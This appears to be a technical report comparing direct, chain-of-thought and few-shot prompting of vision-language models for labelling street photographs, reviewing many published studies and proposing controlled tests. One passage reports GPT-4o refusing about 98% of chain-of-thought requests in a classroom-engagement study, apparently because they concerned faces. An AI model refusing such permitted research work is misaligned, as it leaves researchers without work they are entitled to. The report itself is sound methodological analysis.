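|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | 24 | 80% | 40% | 86% | 0.46 |
| CoT | 81 | 45 | 56% | 75% | 83% | 0.53 |

Reasoning raised kappa and lowered accuracy, but it didn't change the model's ability to distinguish the streets. The office could have got the same result by moving the cut-off under the direct prompt.

The original bank-robbery experiment had a related ambiguity. Because the robber was in every line-up, the results couldn't show whether describing him made people worse at recognising him or only more reluctant to choose anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added line-ups without him. Describing him straight after the film did not reduce people's ability to tell guilty from innocent suspects, but describing him 20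 minutes later did. A change in threshold therefore can't explain the whole effect in people. It also can't explain Tyler and colleagues' result, because a simple shift towards answering "same person" would have raised accuracy on matching photographs, and that accuracy hardly changed.

The evidence for models is indirect. Pitta and colleagues changed how often a VLM gave one label by reordering the options, so a prompt can shift a model's preference between labels. In the warehouse test, thinking may have raised accuracy on safety risks partly by making models report fewer of them. But a change in the threshold for saying "yes" can't easily explain the losses when models had to choose one of five faces.

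To check for a moved threshold, the office needs a score for each photograph under both prompts, such as the share of repeated runs that end in "unwelcoming". It can then calculate how often a randomly chosen unwelcoming street scores higher than a randomly chosen welcoming one. If that figure is lower with CoT, the model has become worse at telling the streets apart, not just moved its threshold.

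### When words should help

Reasoning in words should help when the label follows from parts that a model can name, compare or count. For example, a model might be asked whether a street crossing has a dropped kerb on each side, textured paving, a pedestrian signal and unbroken stripes. It can check these four conditions one at a time, write down each result and combine them. A model asked to identify a face has no such list of conditions to check.

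Even with a list of conditions, the model has to see each part correctly. If it judges each of four conditions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass only 81% of the crossings that meet all four (0.95⁴).

Experiments show that the effect of describing a perception depends partly on whether people have suitable words for it. Chin and Schooler describe a study in which people tasted a wine, described it and then tried to identify it among others. Describing the wine made untrained drinkers worse at identifying it, but not trained experts, who had words for what they tasted. In another study, describing mushrooms helped people who had learned concepts for telling them apart, and hindered those who had only practised recognising them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that saying a target's name aloud speeds up visual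 search, but hinders it when the name fits the target poorly.

Written reasoning has the best chance of raising agreement when the annotators applied written criteria themselves and the prompt contains the same criteria. Without shared criteria, analysing reasons can make a person's judgements agree less with other people's. In an experiment that Chin and Schooler review, people who listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who only tasted the jams.

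### A test with three conditions

The office can find out which explanation fits its own task by labelling the same photographs in three ways, with the same final question and readout:

1. **Direct answer.** The model sees the photograph and gives a label at once.
2. **Description, then answer.** The model describes the photograph and gives a label with the photograph still in context.
3. **Description alone.** The model gets the same description in a new conversation, without the photograph, and gives a label.

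| Explanation | What the office should see |
|---|---|
| Words too coarse | Description alone agrees with people much less than the direct answer does |
| Attention leaves the image | After a description, labels are almost the same with and without the photograph, even when the description omits something important |
| Reasoning defends a favoured label | The direct label survives even when the office swaps in a description that points the other way |
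| Threshold moves | The number of streets flagged changes, but their ranking doesn't |

Suppose a model's labels match the human majority on 240 of the 300 photographs when it answers directly, 222 when it describes the photograph first, and 220 when it is given only the description. If the last two sets of labels are nearly identical, the description has left out something useful and the model isn't recovering it from the photograph. If the labels from the description alone instead matched on 240, the description would contain enough information, and the drop with the photograph present would need another explanation.

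The descriptions have to leave out judgements. If a description calls the street "pleasant", it reveals the label, and the third condition would measure little more than the model's ability to copy it. The model should also write the description before it gets the question. Otherwise it may choose details that fit the label it would already give, and the description alone would reproduce that label even if it captured little of how the street looks.

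## What labelled examples in the prompt do

Labelled examples can show a rule that is hard to put into words. The people who judged the city's streets gave no reasons, but their labels record where they drew the line between "welcoming" and "unwelcoming".

Labelled examples can convey the format of the answer, the set of labels, how common each label is, and where annotators place the boundary between labels. A model can pick up the first three from the text alone. To learn the boundary, it has to connect each label with what the photograph shows.

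In the office's few-shot prompt, the instruction already gives the format and the two labels. The examples wrongly imply that half of all streets are unwelcoming, when the majority of annotators found only 60 of the 300 unwelcoming. They also do little to clarify the boundary between the labels, because a street with café tables and an underpass with a broken lamp are easy cases that a model would probably get right without help. Two similar terraced streets with closed shops, one labelled "welcoming" and the other "unwelcoming", would make that boundary much clearer.

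Labelled examples should help most with perceptual labels. It is clear what counts as a yes to "Is there a bench?", but "Is this street welcoming?" leaves open how much a closed shutter matters, and the annotators' labels are the only evidence of how much it mattered to them. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks that are clear without examples from tasks that make no sense without them. Perceptual classification falls between the two, since a model can attempt it without examples but can't know the annotators' standards.

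### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested whether it works as well with images as with text by presenting the same puzzles as sentences and as pictures. Each puzzle contained several coloured shapes, including one with an odd colour and one with an odd shape. The model had to name either the odd colour or the odd shape, and only the examples showed which.

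| Model | No examples, text | No examples, pictures | Four examples, text | Four examples, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

Without examples, even a model that spots both odd objects has to guess which one to name, so it will be right about half the time on average. Picture examples raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, so the models learned from them. Text examples raised it by 30 to 50 points.

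With pictures, the models more often followed the wrong rule, and more often followed the right rule but named the wrong object. In the middle layers, attention connected each example's label to the correct object, even when the model then answered wrongly. The end of the question drew on the examples only in later layers, where that connection had weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models can work out the rule but don't reliably apply it to the new picture.

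An experiment tested whether this attention mattered by spreading it evenly over all image tokens. Three models' scores fell to between 45% and 52%, close to their scores without examples. Gemma-3-27B's score fell to zero, which suggests that the intervention damaged more than the model's use of the examples.

### Examples that add little, or do harm

Examples help less on ordinary questions about images. Huang and colleagues compared each model's score without examples to its best score with one, two, four or eight. On three benchmarks that require reasoning, the best few-shot score was higher in only 15 of 42 comparisons. On OK-VQA, which asks common-sense questions about photographs, it was higher for 10 of 12 model versions. But taking the best of four results favours the examples, and some of the gain probably comes from showing the model the answer format. Llama-3.2-11B's score rose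 from 20% to 44% on OK-VQA, which accepts only certain short answers.

An older model, OpenFlamingo, improved steadily with examples from the same dataset as the question, but hardly at all with examples from another dataset that posed the same kind of task. If it had learned how to do the task from the examples, both kinds should have helped.

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested more directly whether models use the example images. They gave seven models example images with captions and asked for a caption for a new image. Replacing the example images with black ones changed most models' scores little. This doesn't prove that the models can't use images, because the examples were the closest visual matches to the new image. Their captions alone already described something similar.

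The same study compared Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. The tuned version wrote better captions without examples, but its few-shot score was about 20 points lower on CIDEr-D, a measure of overlap with human captions. Tuning seems to have made the model rely less on the examples. All seven models are old and fairly small, and captioning is a different task from choosing a label.

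Examples can also make a capable model much worse. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, gave models increasing numbers of correctly labelled small photographs from four categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. In a second condition, arbitrary words replaced the category names, so a model could beat the 25% expected by chance only by connecting the example images with their labels. The table shows accuracy with no examples and with the largest number in the main comparison (8 or 16, depending on the model).

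| Model | Real category names | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

For Qwen2-VL-2B, a single example caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43%, and 83% of answers repeated that example's label. The model still gave valid labels, so unreadable replies can't explain the drop.

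Examples can also hurt commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% with four examples and then partly recovered, though this was a single run on at most 40 pictures. It still learned the arbitrary labels, so it could use example images.

Of these tests, the arbitrary-label condition is the closest to learning where annotators draw the line between classes, because only the examples contain the information needed. Some models pass it, but cats and aeroplanes are easier to tell apart than streets near that line. Examples can also improve results without teaching a model where the line is. Both Qwen2-VL models improved with examples on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and Rostami attributes this to the models learning the answer format.

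### Examples that correct a model's expectations

The strongest evidence in favour of examples comes from pictures that contradict the usual patterns in a model's training data. For instance, a model may answer that a peacock has two legs even when the picture shows three. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using five tasks that included counting legs and naming an animal's colour. Some pictures matched the usual patterns and others had been edited to contradict them.

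With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the contradictory pictures and by 2.9 on the others. The 32B version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and fell by 1.6 on the others. Learning the answer format should have helped with both kinds, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The example images mattered too. On leg counting, the 32B model scored 32% without examples, 54% with 16, and 28% with the same 16 when their images were blank.

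Smaller models often lost accuracy when the prompt included labelled examples. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 64% to 22% when asked which way an object was facing. Examples also couldn't make up for a weak ability. They didn't reliably help Qwen3-VL models count shapes when there were 8 to 16 of them.

A few examples with murals might help the office in a similar way if a model treats every painted wall as a sign of neglect but the annotators like murals. However, the examples in the leg task only had to get the model to look, because the number of legs is visible in the new picture. The office's examples would have to convey the annotators' standards, which aren't visible in a new photograph.

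### Comparing the new image with one example at a time

Ordinary few-shot prompts may also fail because they ask a model to handle all the examples at once. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, instead showed the model the new image with one example and asked whether both belonged to the same class. They repeated this for every example and chose the class with the highest average score for "Yes":

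$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_n \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(\text{Yes} \mid e_{n,k}, q).$$

Here *q* is the new image, *e*ₙ,ₖ is example *k* of class *n*, and *s* is the model's raw score for the token "Yes" before conversion to a probability. The main tests had five classes with one example each. Six datasets were standard benchmarks, and six covered less familiar subjects such as hieroglyphs and Lego bricks.

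| Model and datasets | No examples | All examples in one prompt | One comparison per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 95.1% | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, less familiar | 57.0% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard | 92.2% | 76.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, less familiar | 47.9% | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| InternVL3-8B, standard | 90.7% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, less familiar | 50.8% | 49.5% | 72.5% |

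Ordinary examples lowered accuracy on subjects the models already knew and mostly raised it on the others. When names such as "Class 1" replaced the real class names, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B dropped to 28% and 23% with the ordinary prompt, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Separate comparisons brought both back to about 80%, so the models could compare images well enough but didn't when all the examples were in one prompt. Part of the improvement may come from reading a score instead of written text, which also helped Hallmen and colleagues.

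With eight examples, the office would need to run 2,400 comparisons for 300 photographs, using a model that provides access to its token scores. The method may also work less well for streets than for hieroglyphs. Two pictures of the same hieroglyph look alike, but a square with a fountain and a leafy side street can both be welcoming without looking similar.

### How majority labels can mislead

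A majority label may not follow any one person's standards, which makes the rule behind it hard to infer from a few examples. Suppose annotator A calls a street welcoming if it has trees, B if the buildings are in good repair, and C if the shops are open. The office uses these four streets as examples:

| Street | Trees (A) | Good repair (B) | Open shops (C) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
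| 1 | Yes | No | No | Unwelcoming |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Welcoming |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Welcoming |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Unwelcoming |

In all four, the majority label matches C's. A model could reasonably infer that open shops determine the label and call the side street with the closed shutter unwelcoming. But that street has trees and well-kept houses, so A and B outvote C and the majority label is "welcoming". The problem gets worse if different people label different photographs, because two almost identical streets can end up with opposite labels.

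Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, looked for this effect in text labelled for emotions and moral values. They gave six language models 45 examples, keeping the texts and their order fixed and changing only whether the labels came from one annotator or the majority. They then scored each model against further labels from the same source. When the sources were ranked by score, the majority was in the lower half in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the models usually reproduced individuals' labels better.

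This fits the idea that combining labels makes them less consistent, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't involve images. The researchers conclude that other factors limit the models more.

Using one annotator's labels would give the model more consistent examples, but it would teach the model that person's standards. The model might then agree more with that annotator and less with the majority, and reporting only the agreement with that annotator would overstate how well the model agrees with people. Using photographs that all three annotators labelled the same way avoids this problem, but these tend to be easy cases far from the boundary between categories.

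### Choosing the examples

**Keeping examples out of the test.** A photograph used as an example comes with its answer, so scoring the model on it inflates agreement. Scoring the model on another photograph of the same street can have the same effect. The office should set the examples aside first and score every prompt on the same remaining photographs. Suppose the direct prompt matches people on 240 of 300 photographs (80%), and the office uses eight of its 60 mistakes as examples. If the few-shot prompt then matches people on 240 of the remaining 292, it scores 82.2%. This looks like a gain of 2.2 points, but the direct prompt has the same score on those 292 photographs.

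A test with too few examples may understate how much examples can help, because they may not show the model where the boundary between categories lies. Too many examples can overload the model. In the tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B improved with four examples and then got worse with 16. Trying several numbers of examples and reporting the best result on the test photographs overstates the benefit, so the office should choose the number using photographs that are not in the test.

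Testing few-shot prompting with a single set of examples can make it look better or worse than it is. Wang, Wu and colleagues drew ten sets for each task. On leg counting, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy by about 21 points, but the standard deviation across sets was 15 points. Some of that variation came from randomness in the model's answers.

Choosing examples that resemble each new photograph can raise agreement simply because the model copies their labels. Copying works when similar streets share a label but fails near the boundary between labels, where they often don't. In Huang and colleagues' tests, similar examples helped an ordinary Llama model on several benchmarks but hurt LLaVA-CoT, a version trained to reason.

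The order of the examples matters if the model copies the last label. It will then flag too many streets if the last example is "unwelcoming" and too few if it is "welcoming". The office can check for this bias by running the same examples in two orders that end with different labels. Averaging the results from both orders reduces the bias, but if the model is mostly copying, the examples are of little use in any order.

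**Label balance.** If the prompt has equal numbers of examples for each label, a model can't improve merely by learning which label is more common. But only one in five of the office's streets is unwelcoming, so an equal mix may make the model flag too many. Accuracy could then fall even while kappa rose, as with any change of threshold. Using mostly "welcoming" examples could make the model flag too few. If the office can read the model's probabilities, it can keep the mix equal and correct the number of flags by adjusting the threshold.

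Examples that contain only a label can make a reasoning model less likely to work through the question. With eight such examples, LLaVA-CoT scored 42% on a multi-step reasoning benchmark. Adding reasoning to the examples in the model's usual format raised the score to 51%, still below the 56% it scored without examples.

### Swapped images and blank images

A gain from examples doesn't by itself show that the model has learned where the annotators divide "welcoming" from "unwelcoming", but two controls help to test this. The first swaps images between "welcoming" and "unwelcoming" examples, which makes every pairing of image and label wrong and keeps the text the same. This is better than shuffling the labels at random, which can change which label comes last and, with two examples of each label, leaves the labels unchanged one time in six. The second control keeps the text and replaces each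 example image with a blank one of the same size.

| Result compared with the correct examples | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Agreement stays the same with swapped and with blank images | The gain comes from the format, the label set or the label frequencies |
| Agreement stays the same with swapped images but falls with blank ones | The model uses the images to recognise the kind of task, or blank images confuse it |
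| Agreement falls below the direct prompt with swapped images | The model follows the pairings, including wrong ones |

When Wang, Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels of 32 examples of simple drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 58%, down from 81% without examples, while the 2B version stayed at about 64%. The larger model was using the labels, so a drop in this control is a good sign. It also means that mislabelled examples can do more harm to a model that learns well from examples.

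Results with blank images are harder to interpret because blank images are unusual inputs. In the leg-counting test, they lowered accuracy below its level with no examples, so the blanks themselves did some harm. A drop with blank images is convincing evidence that the model learned from the image-label pairings only if swapping the images also lowers accuracy.

The office should run the controls with several sets of examples. Suppose the model matches people on an average of 225 photographs with the direct prompt, 240 with the correct examples and 238 with the swapped images. Nearly all of the gain would then come from something other than seeing where the annotators draw the line, and a clearer instruction might produce the same gain.

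## Why the same prompt helps one model and harms another

No published study appears to have compared direct, few-shot and CoT prompts across several model families, using the same images and human annotators. Such a study would show whether a prompt's effect depends on the model (a prompt-by-model interaction). The closest studies leave out few-shot prompts, and some of the differences they report come from replies without a usable label.

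### Comparisons without few-shot prompts

In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) had models rate how engaged students looked, from 0 to 3. A minimal prompt gave only the scale, a rubric prompt described typical behaviour at each level, and a CoT prompt had the model describe faces and posture before rating. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa on 1,168 classroom photographs.

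| Model | Minimal | Rubric | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.154 | 0.582 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.298 | 0.508 | 0.000 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.027 | 0.224 | −0.027 |

CoT seems to help GPT-4o compared with the minimal prompt, but its apparent harm to Qwen may come from how Qwen's replies were recorded. Qwen's accuracy and average error under CoT are exactly what a model would get by answering 2 for every photograph. The researchers' script recorded GPT-4o's refusals as 2 in another test, so it may have done the same with Qwen replies it couldn't parse.

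That other test used 300 webcam pictures of individual students. GPT-4o refused about 98% of the CoT requests, apparently because they asked about a person's face. When the refusals were scored as 2, GPT-4o was still more accurate with CoT than with either of the other two prompts. LLaVA's kappa rose from 0.037 with the minimal prompt to 0.101 with CoT, but it ranged from 0.008 to 0.101 across repeated runs of the same CoT prompt.

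The rubric's advantage on the classroom photographs may also come from how the researchers made the labels. Annotators had marked behaviours such as raising a hand or using a phone, and Goyal and colleagues converted these annotations into an average engagement score. A prompt that describes behaviour is well suited to matching these labels.

*Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (Jiang and Chen, 2025) measured models against experts' opinions. Experts and models chose the better of two artworks with the same subject and style, and the researchers turned the choices into rankings. Besides plain CoT, they tested ArtCoT, which has the model analyse both works in detail and then judge them as a critic. The table shows the correlation between each model's ranking and the experts'.

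| Model | What it ranked | Direct | Plain CoT | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Art generators | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Art generators | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Art generators | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | Single works | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single works | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Single works | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

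Even within one study, the model that plain CoT harmed most depended on the task. It was Gemini for ranking generators and Claude for ranking single works. Several of the lower correlations were not significantly different from zero. ArtCoT raised all three models' correlations on both rankings. The researchers dropped pairs on which the experts' judgements tied, so the results provide little evidence about works that divide opinion.

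*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) kept the prompt fixed and switched thinking mode on and off in three models from different developers, GLM-5v Turbo, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The models rated the creativity of 992 generated images and 1,500 sketches that people had also rated. Without thinking, their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, and thinking did not improve them. This is the best evidence in this report on how well recent models agree with human opinion.

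None of these studies can show whether the models that gain from examples are also the ones that gain from reasoning.

### Ten models on questions about people in pictures

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) compares ten open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. The models answered 5,095 multiple-choice questions about what people in pictures from many cultures feel, believe or intend. Each question has four options, one of them correct. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and human reviewers checked them.

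The table gives accuracy with a direct prompt, with plain CoT ("Let's think step by step"), and with compositional CoT, in which the model first lists the relevant objects, their attributes and their relations. The last column is an estimate, explained below, of how many plain CoT replies contained a readable answer.

| Model | Released | Direct | CoT | Compositional CoT | Readable CoT replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
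| InstructBLIP | May 2023 | 25.7% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 100% |
| IDEFICS-9B | Aug 2023 | 21.0% | 46.6% | 47.1% | 75% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Aug 2023 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 62.4% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sep 2023 | 43.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | Jan 2024 | 71.3% | 60.9% | 76.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Aug 2024 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Sep 2024 | 15.8% | 41.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
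| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jan 2025 | 93.9% | 39.2% | 92.4% | 43% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Mar 2025 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Aug 2025 | 88.2% | 31.9% | 91.6% | 35% |

With replies limited to 256 tokens, CoT appeared to help most of the oldest models and to lower the scores of two of the newest, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5, by more than 50 points each. Those two often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. With 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL reached 90.7% and InternVL-3.5 reached 92.0%, which meant a loss of only 3.2 points for one and a gain of 3.8 for the other.

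Al Nazi and colleagues repeated the test with longer limits only for those two models, but their published scores allow a rough check on the rest. Suppose a share *r* of replies contains a readable answer and a share *a* of those answers is correct. Accuracy is then *A* = *ra*. If errors and unreadable replies are spread evenly over the four options, the F1 score (averaged over the options) and the readable share are

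$$F_1 = \frac{2ra}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{2A}{F_1} - 1.$$

By this estimate, 43% of Qwen2.5-VL's replies were readable, and 92% of those were correct. That is close to the model's accuracy with more tokens, so the estimate seems sound for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-Next, about 82% of readable CoT replies were correct, compared with 71% of all direct answers. CoT may therefore have improved LLaVA-Next's accuracy despite the apparent loss, unless the model finished its replies mainly on easier questions.

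Some of the gains may come from fixing a failure to answer properly. IDEFICS scored 21.0% with the direct prompt, and its F1 of 0.093 is about what a model would get by nearly always choosing the same letter. Llama-3.2 scored 15.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its direct replies probably contained no valid letter.

The benchmark is also a poor test of visual judgement. Without the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL scored between 90% and 95% on its three parts. The correct option was often the most pleasant one, and models could choose it from the text alone. CoT's small effect on the newer models here therefore doesn't show that it would have little effect when they judge streets.

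### Room for improvement

When a model already matches people well with a direct prompt, another prompt can correct few errors but could turn many correct labels into wrong ones. On the cultural questions, the biggest gains went to models with very low direct-prompt scores. On Hallmen and colleagues' portraits, the multi-shot prompt also helped the Gemini model that had been at chance and hurt the one that had been doing well.

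Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Suppose several models would each match the annotators on an average of 240 of the city office's 300 photographs, whichever prompt is used. Their actual scores would typically vary by about seven photographs. The highest score with the direct prompt would probably be due partly to luck, so that model would tend to score lower with CoT even though CoT had no effect.

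To avoid this, the office can use half of its photographs to measure each model's starting level and the other half to measure the change between prompts. If models with low scores on the first half still gain more on the second, luck does not explain the difference.

A high starting level doesn't rule out improvement either. When ranking art generators, Gemini had the highest correlation under direct prompting and lost the most with plain CoT. ArtCoT raised its correlation from 0.51 to 0.74, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than how much room the model had to improve.

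### Model size

Larger models may write more accurate reasoning, which would make CoT more useful to them. Wei and colleagues found that only the largest text models benefited from CoT. The evidence from images is inconsistent.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL on 300 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures. The table compares the thinking and non-thinking ("instruct") variants of each size.

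| Size | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 53.7% | 72.0% |
| 4B | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| 8B | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| 32B | 81.7% | 83.3% |

On MathVista, the thinking variant of the smallest model, 2B, had by far the largest advantage. With only 300 questions, gaps of up to about seven points could be chance, so the results at the other three sizes don't show a trend. In *PerceptionComp*, by contrast, only the largest Qwen3-VL model gained appreciably from thinking. This difference may arise because the 2B model's direct score was far below the others on MathVista, while all three sizes had similar direct scores on *PerceptionComp*'s video questions.

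Model size also seems to affect agreement with people. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found that models with 27 to 38 billion parameters tended to agree better with human judgements of materials than smaller ones. That may help the office choose a model, but it doesn't help decide whether to add reasoning to the prompt.

### The quality of the visual encoder

Because reasoning can build on a misread photograph, CoT should help more when a model has a better visual encoder.

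Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label features of the reasoning in 7,000 VLM replies. When the visual claims were accurate, 87.8% of the final answers were correct, compared with 26.9% when they were not. Whether a reply mentioned details of the image made almost no difference to its accuracy. Thinking models ignored relevant parts of the image less often than instruct models (36.0% of replies against 47.4%) but described things that weren't there more often (24.7% against 18.0%).

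These figures fit the explanation, but GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labelled the replies, so it may have been more likely to mark a visual claim wrong when the final answer was wrong. The errors may also come from the language model, which can misdescribe features that the encoder captured correctly. In the art comparisons, both kinds of CoT used the same encoders, so ArtCoT's gains suggest that poor vision was not the main problem there.

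A direct test would replace only the encoder, but this is difficult because developers train the encoder and the rest of the model to work together. A simpler test would give every model the same human-written description of each photograph and ask it to reason from that. If CoT still helped one model and harmed another, differences in vision could not be the whole reason.

### Instruction tuning

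An instruction-tuned model is more likely to return a usable label when asked for one, so CoT has fewer formatting failures to fix. This may be why CoT added little for some of the newer models on the cultural questions. Tuning may also change how much a model uses example images, as it seemed to with Idefics2's captions.

Tuning can also bias models in ways that a prompt doesn't easily change. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the high scores without pictures to a tendency to choose positive descriptions, and trace that tendency to training for helpfulness and safety. A model with this tendency might call most streets "welcoming" whatever the prompt. However, the newer models are also better at vision and language, and the study did not compare any model before and after tuning.

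### Training on checkable answers

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. This may teach a model to look for a single correct answer even when people reasonably disagree.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect in three text tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot reply. Its 60 set-ups combine five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a predicted distribution of labels. It compares DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base and trained on human feedback, both with and without CoT.

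One of their measures is the average gap, over *N* texts, between the actual share of annotators who chose a label and the predicted share (the *p* with a hat):

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} |p_d - \hat{p}_d|.$$

The table averages the published results over five datasets, using only texts on which annotators strongly disagreed. The models output the share directly, and lower numbers are better.

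| Model and reasoning | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no CoT | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary model, CoT | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

CoT helped the ordinary models, which then did better than the reasoning models. Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The effect is less uniform than this suggests, because when the prompt had no examples, the reasoning models still did slightly better on average than ordinary models without CoT. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

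The result changes when the goal is to predict the majority label. When the researchers asked for the most likely label and sampled ten replies, the reasoning models predicted the majority better in 62.5% of comparisons. A reasoning model might therefore suit the office better for assigning one label per street than for finding which streets divide opinion.

Few-shot examples brought predictions closer to the actual shares in 80% of the comparisons on hate speech, but in none of those on chatbot replies.

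To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output treated all annotators as applying the guidelines the same way, while V3's output accounted for their different backgrounds.

This fits the proposed mechanism, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the smaller R1 models to imitate the largest one's outputs instead of applying reinforcement learning to them directly. Nyandwi and colleagues also found that some behaviours of reasoning models appear before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, the thinking version of the text model OLMo-3 corrected itself in 34.5% of replies, compared with 1.0% for the instruct version.

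Applying these findings to images calls for caution for other reasons too. The text experiments' prompts told models to consider why annotators might disagree and asked for a share, whereas the office's prompts ask for a label. Disagreement about a street may also depend on what people notice in the photograph, which text experiments can't test. A VLM that misses a closed shutter could predict disagreement badly even if its training left it good at imagining different opinions.

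### Reasoning already built in

A model that already reasons before every answer may gain little from a prompt that tells it to reason. Meincke and colleagues found only small changes when they added "Think step by step" to questions for such models. This explanation leaves open whether the built-in reasoning itself brings the model's labels closer to people's.

In the art comparisons, the thinking models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had correlations of 0.15 and 0.25 with the experts' ranking of art generators. All three ordinary models had higher correlations with plain CoT. Jiang and Chen did not run the same two thinking models with thinking off, so the results don't establish whether built-in reasoning hurts aesthetic judgement. Orwig and Beaty made that comparison on creativity and found no improvement with thinking on.

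Built-in reasoning seems more useful when a model can discover and correct its own mistakes. Among the models Nyandwi and colleagues tested, the thinking group scored 36.5% on visual puzzles, compared with 29.7% for the instruct group. On LogiQA2, a text benchmark of logical arguments, the instruct group scored higher, 58.4% to 54.1%, and took more shortcuts. The researchers suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's structure is often enough to answer LogiQA2 questions. Quick recognition may also be enough for judging a street, though this is only an analogy.

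### What can isolate a cause

Comparing model families can't show which of these explanations is right, because families differ in their encoders, language models, training data and tuning. Newer models tend to be better in several of these ways at once, so even if only one of the improvements changed the effect of CoT, the others would still appear to matter. Testing more families doesn't help if the same properties keep improving together.

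Switching thinking on and off in one model doesn't change its weights. If the prompt, sampling settings and readout also stay the same, and the token limit leaves room for an answer, any consistent change comes from the thinking. This shows whether thinking helps that model, but not why it affects another model differently.

Separately released thinking and instruct variants are less well matched because, as Nyandwi and colleagues caution, they differ in more than one stage of training. Nyandwi and colleagues also ran the two variants of Qwen3-VL-8B with different sampling settings and token limits. When a benchmark had its own CoT prompt, the instruct models got it too, so some tests compared two kinds of reasoning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, researchers would need versions of one model saved immediately before and after that stage.

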